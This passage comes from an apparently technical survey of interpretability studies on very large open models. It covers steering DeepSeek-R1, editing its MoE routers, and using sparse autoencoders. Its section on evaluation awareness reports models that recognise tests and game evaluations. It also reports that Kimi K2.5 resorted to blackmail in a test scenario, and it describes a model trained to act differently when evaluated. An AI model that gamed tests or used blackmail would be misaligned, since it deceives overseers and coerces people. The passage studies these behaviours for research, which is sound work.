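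The finding means that a serving engine has to start the edit partway through generation. With the mask from the section on serving engines, m would be 0 for the prompt and the opening and 1 for every later token. The opening varies in length, so the software has to monitor the generated text to detect where it ends. A researcher can avoid this by supplying a fixed opening as part of the prompt, but can then study only responses that begin that way.

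R1 also reacted unusually to strong edits. In most models, strengthening a feature makes the text increasingly fixated on it until the text becomes incoherent. With some features in R1, the steered behaviour appeared at first, but as the strength increased further, the model returned to its original behaviour before becoming incoherent. Goodfire illustrates this kind of steering with a division feature on the question "What is 1024 times 2?" and a feature for answering quickly on a question about the meaning of life.

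Goodfire suggests that reasoning models learn to notice when their internal state is confused and correct for it. Switches between experts could produce the same pattern. A stronger edit at layer 37 may push later routers past the threshold for selecting different experts, which may then cancel the edit's effect. R1 is both an MoE model and a reasoning model, so either property could explain its difference from dense models without reasoning training.

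Fixing the routing could help separate the two explanations. Suppose an edit works at strength 6 but not at strength 9. The researcher would record the experts selected for each token at strength 6, then force the same selections at strength 9. If the steered next word becomes likely again, expert switches caused at least part of the reversal. Both runs must use the same text because each recorded selection belongs to a particular token.

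Goodfire says it has not yet investigated either finding systematically. Two worked examples show that the starting position and strength need testing on a model like R1, but not how often either problem occurs.

### Recording and editing R1's routers

Dahlke and colleagues studied R1 through its expert choices. They ran the model on eight H100 NVL accelerators with 94 GB of memory each, for a total of 752 GB, which is enough for the 8-bit weights. They modified vLLM to record the experts selected in every MoE layer for both prompt and generated tokens.

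For each prompt, they counted how often its tokens selected each expert. The result is a map with 58 rows and 256 columns, or 14,848 entries. To find experts associated with a behaviour, they averaged the maps of prompts that produced it and subtracted the average over the other prompts:

difference = average map with the behaviour − average map without it

One map contains little information because a prompt of ten tokens produces only 10 × 58 × 8 = 4,640 selections, an average of 0.31 per entry. The comparison therefore needs many prompts, and Dahlke and colleagues generated 756 from a template that asks what happened at a certain time and place. Raw counts also grow with the number of tokens. The template limits this problem because its prompts have similar lengths, but with more varied prompts it would be safer to compare the share of tokens routed to each expert.

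The maps of prompts about recent times, such as "yesterday" and "last month", lay close together in a two-dimensional plot. These prompts are similar in both wording and meaning, so the plot cannot show whether the routers respond to the wording or the meaning.

In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) compared which experts a model selected for pairs of sentences that used the same word, either in the same sense or in different senses. The word "bank", for example, can mean the side of a river or a financial institution. They took 1,000 pairs from the Words in Context dataset. The prompt asked the model to define the word, and a prefilled line of reasoning ended with that word. They then counted how many selected experts the two sentences had in common at each layer.

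To compare models with different numbers of experts, they calculated

score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

where the expected overlap is that of random selections. R1 selects 8 of 256 experts, so two random selections share 8 × 8 / 256 = 0.25 experts on average. Mixtral selects 2 of 8, which gives 0.5. If two sentences share five experts in R1, the score is (5 − 0.25) / (8 − 0.25) = 0.61. If they share one expert in Mixtral, it is (1 − 0.5) / (2 − 0.5) = 0.33.

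The overlap was lower when the senses differed in R1, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B. Averaged across layers, the difference was statistically significant in all three (p < 0.001). It was largest in the middle layers and increased with model size. Olson and colleagues caution that R1's result could be stronger because it has more experts. That can't explain the increase between the two Mixtral models, because both have eight experts per layer. However, sentences that use a word in the same sense also tend to share a topic, so the routers may respond to the topic rather than to the word's sense.

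A further experiment looked for experts that specialise in ways of reasoning. Olson and colleagues had R1 play 100 steps of DiscoveryWorld, a simulated laboratory where it had to tune crystals to start a reactor. They ran the model in vLLM on Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerators and saved 200,000 vectors from the input of the router at layer 7. On these they trained a sparse autoencoder with 28,672 entries, four times the width of the residual stream:

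z = max(0, W_enc·x + b)

x̂ = W_dec·z

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + 5·‖z‖₁

The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second term adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero.

One entry was active on "Wait", "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which suggests doubt about the current plan. For each of ten tokens that activate this entry, the paper lists the five experts that ran most often. Experts 133 and 136 each appear for eight of the ten tokens. Olson and colleagues take this as a sign that experts specialise in types of thought.

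The evidence for this is weaker than for word senses. Experts 81, 89 and 138 often ran for "Wait" and "hypothesis", but they also often ran for words such as "reactor" and "microscope", and two of the three often ran for "it". They may run often on this kind of text regardless of the word. Comparing the ten tokens with random sets of ten from the same transcripts would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

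The autoencoder was also trained on only 200,000 saved vectors. Goodfire's dataset for Kimi K2 Thinking has 15,000 times as many tokens. Training ran for 30,000 steps of 4,096 vectors each, so it used each saved vector about 600 times. The features may therefore describe one game in one setting better than they describe R1's reasoning in general.

Olson and colleagues only observed routing, while Dahlke and colleagues also changed it, mostly for ten experts at a time (0.07% of the routed experts). To switch an expert off, they used the weight edit described earlier, which doesn't let another expert take its place. To switch one on, they added it to the selected set, removed the selected expert with the lowest weight if necessary, gave the new one the highest weight in the set and rescaled all eight weights.

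For example, suppose the eight weights are 0.30, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.04. The forced expert replaces the last one and receives 0.30, which brings the total to 1.26. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 shrinks each by about a fifth, so the forced expert and the original top expert each end up with about 0.24. An effect of this edit could therefore come partly from weakening the experts that were already running.

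Dahlke and colleagues edited the routers of R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, and switched the language of its reasoning from English to Chinese in 10% of their test prompts. The method used no training or stored activations. Because it failed on the other 90%, the edited experts do not act as a simple language switch. The shared experts, attention and the remaining routed experts could all keep the text in English.

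### Steering Kimi K2 Thinking

Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on residual vectors it had collected from Kimi K2 Thinking, then used the autoencoder's features to steer the model's reasoning on coding tasks. An operator can turn a feature up or down while the model is generating text.

Live control is technically difficult because the steering strength has to change between two decode steps without disturbing other requests. Goodfire demonstrates it with pictures of features and steered text, but reports no success rate, number of prompts or comparison with random vectors. The demonstration shows that an edit can reach the reasoning of a trillion-parameter model during generation, but readers cannot tell whether a typical feature works or Goodfire picked the best ones.

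Goodfire argues that steering is valuable here because prompts generally change a model's answer and not its reasoning. That claim is too strong, since people can ask a model to reason briefly or in another language. Comparing a steered run with an unsteered run given a suitable instruction would show what steering adds beyond prompting.

### Evaluation awareness in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

Much of the 2026 work on the largest open models concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, which researchers call evaluation gaming, the test misrepresents how it behaves in real use.

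In March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported signs of evaluation gaming in GLM-5 that it had not found in smaller models. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, also recognised tests, but in a scenario that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, it resorted to blackmail about as often when it mentioned being tested as when it did not.

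Later models also show awareness of being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports on tests of Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro by Neo Research, an evaluation company in Singapore. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% and GLM 5.1 scored 39% on the company's measure of recognising a test and adjusting to it. These scores are based on the models' responses, not their activations.

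Text alone can't show whether awareness of being tested causes the better behaviour. Steering tests this more directly, and Anthropic has used it on Claude. The steering vector v is the average activation on texts that describe a test minus the average on texts that describe real use. Subtracting v from the model's activations should make it act as if nobody were testing it. If it then misbehaves more often, awareness was probably preventing some of the misbehaviour. This conclusion holds only if v changes awareness and little else.

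The institute tried the method on GLM-5 with the blackmail scenario. Smith summarises the outcome in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an article labelled as AI-generated. The team steered all layers at once, as Anthropic had done, and checked with mathematics and tool-use tests that the edits did not ruin the model's abilities. It also tried control vectors made from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, including one pair that differed only in whether a woman puts a book on the top or the bottom shelf.

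By this account, the shelf vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector designed to suppress evaluation awareness. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, while steering towards the top shelf made it often say that it was being tested, and it did not blackmail. The effects did not always grow steadily as the edit got stronger. The article gives no rates or numbers of runs, so the size of these effects needs checking against the institute's own figures.

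If the result holds, one control vector is not enough. A researcher can instead make n control vectors of the same length as v and count how many, b, have an effect at least as large. If v were no different from the controls, the probability of it ranking so high would be

p = (b + 1) / (n + 1)

If none of the 19 controls is as strong as v, p is 1/20, or 0.05. If three are as strong, p is 4/20, or 0.20, and the experiment gives little reason to think that v acts through awareness in particular.

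Steering every layer also makes strengths hard to compare. If the vectors at 60 layers each had length 1 and pointed the same way, they would add a vector of length 60 to the residual stream, ignoring how the edits change the layers' own outputs. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the length would be about √60, or 7.7, so two sets of vectors with equal lengths at every layer can differ greatly in their combined effect. In an MoE model, steering every layer also affects every router, so researchers should record how many expert choices each vector changes.

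*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes similar difficulties in Kimi K2.5, the most evaluation-aware of the open models it surveyed. The paper tested nine ways of deriving a steering vector from contrasting texts. Of the four taken from published descriptions of Claude models, only the contrast between fiction and reality worked on Kimi. That vector changed awareness and harmful behaviour together, so it is unsuitable for testing whether one causes the other.

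A new vector, made by contrasting nudges towards awareness with nudges away from it, could raise or lower awareness and reduced harm at every strength. The paper concludes that this vector captures the tendency to voice awareness rather than harmfulness itself. But if awareness kept the model from doing harm, lowering it should have increased harm. Since harm fell in both directions, the edit may disrupt harmful plans in some other way. Control vectors like those tried on GLM-5 would help test this.

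The same paper describes a model that its researchers had trained to behave differently under evaluation. They split the direction that distinguishes tests from real use into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing an action. Steering with a recognition vector made the model behave more as it would in a test, without a matching increase in statements about being tested. Counting such statements can therefore underestimate a model's awareness of being tested.

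The paper also reports that awareness disappeared, even in capable models, when the system prompt no longer contained instructions to reflect on the situation. Removing those instructions is a useful comparison for steering a large model, because changing a prompt requires no access to activations and can't go wrong on individual ranks.

### Which parts of these models researchers have reached

The table lists the interventions and recordings by site, operation and scale. Two of the cases, the probes in the vLLM-Lens speed benchmark and the routing replay in *MOLT*, also appear in earlier sections.

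| Study | Model | Site | Operation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of Anthropic's concept test | Llama 3.1 405B | residual stream, mainly layer 84 | add a vector | 400 trials, 80 controls |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | layer 37 | read; steer with features | two autoencoders, two steering examples |
| Olson and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | routers; router input at layer 7 | read | 1,000 sentence pairs; 200,000 vectors |
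| Dahlke and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | routers | read; change selected experts and weights | 756 prompts for the main maps; mostly ten experts edited |
| UK AI Security Institute, according to Smith | GLM-5, 744B | all layers | add vectors | one blackmail scenario, several control vectors |
| *MOLT* | GLM-5.2, 753B | routers | force recorded experts during training | 28 updates |
| Goodfire | Kimi K2 Thinking, about 1T | residual stream, one layer | read; steer with features | 3 billion tokens read; steering shown in pictures |
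| *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* | Kimi K2.5, about 1T | activations | steer with contrast vectors | nine strategies |
| vLLM-Lens benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 | residual stream | read with three lie-detection probes | 371 samples per model, timing only |

Nearly all of these studies use either the routers or full-width vectors, often from a single layer. Apart from routing replay, none copies activations from one run into another, so none includes a patching sweep over layers and positions. None edits a single attention head or captures a single expert's output. Dahlke and colleagues come closest because they can set an individual expert's weight, but they do not measure what that expert adds to the residual stream.

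The available software partly explains this pattern. The residual stream and the router's choices are the easiest values to access on a sharded model. Few of the serving tools described earlier can edit individual attention heads, and none of their documentation describes access to a single expert's output.

Computing time is a weaker explanation, at least for short prompts. By the earlier estimate, patching the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B at every layer and position of a 50-token prompt would take a few minutes on 16 accelerators. Getting access to those accelerators and making the software work on them probably takes more time and money than the sweep itself. Budget limits shaped the concept-injection test and kept Wang and colleagues to smaller models.

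Patching works best with two short prompts that match token by token and differ in one fact, and with an answer that a single logit difference can measure. Tests of blackmail or evaluation awareness use long scenarios and free-form responses. Two such runs soon differ in length and wording, so there is no obvious position at which to copy an activation from one to the other. A patching sweep over a prompt of thousands of tokens would also take days. Adding one vector throughout the response avoids both problems, but it shows much less about which part of the model produced the behaviour.
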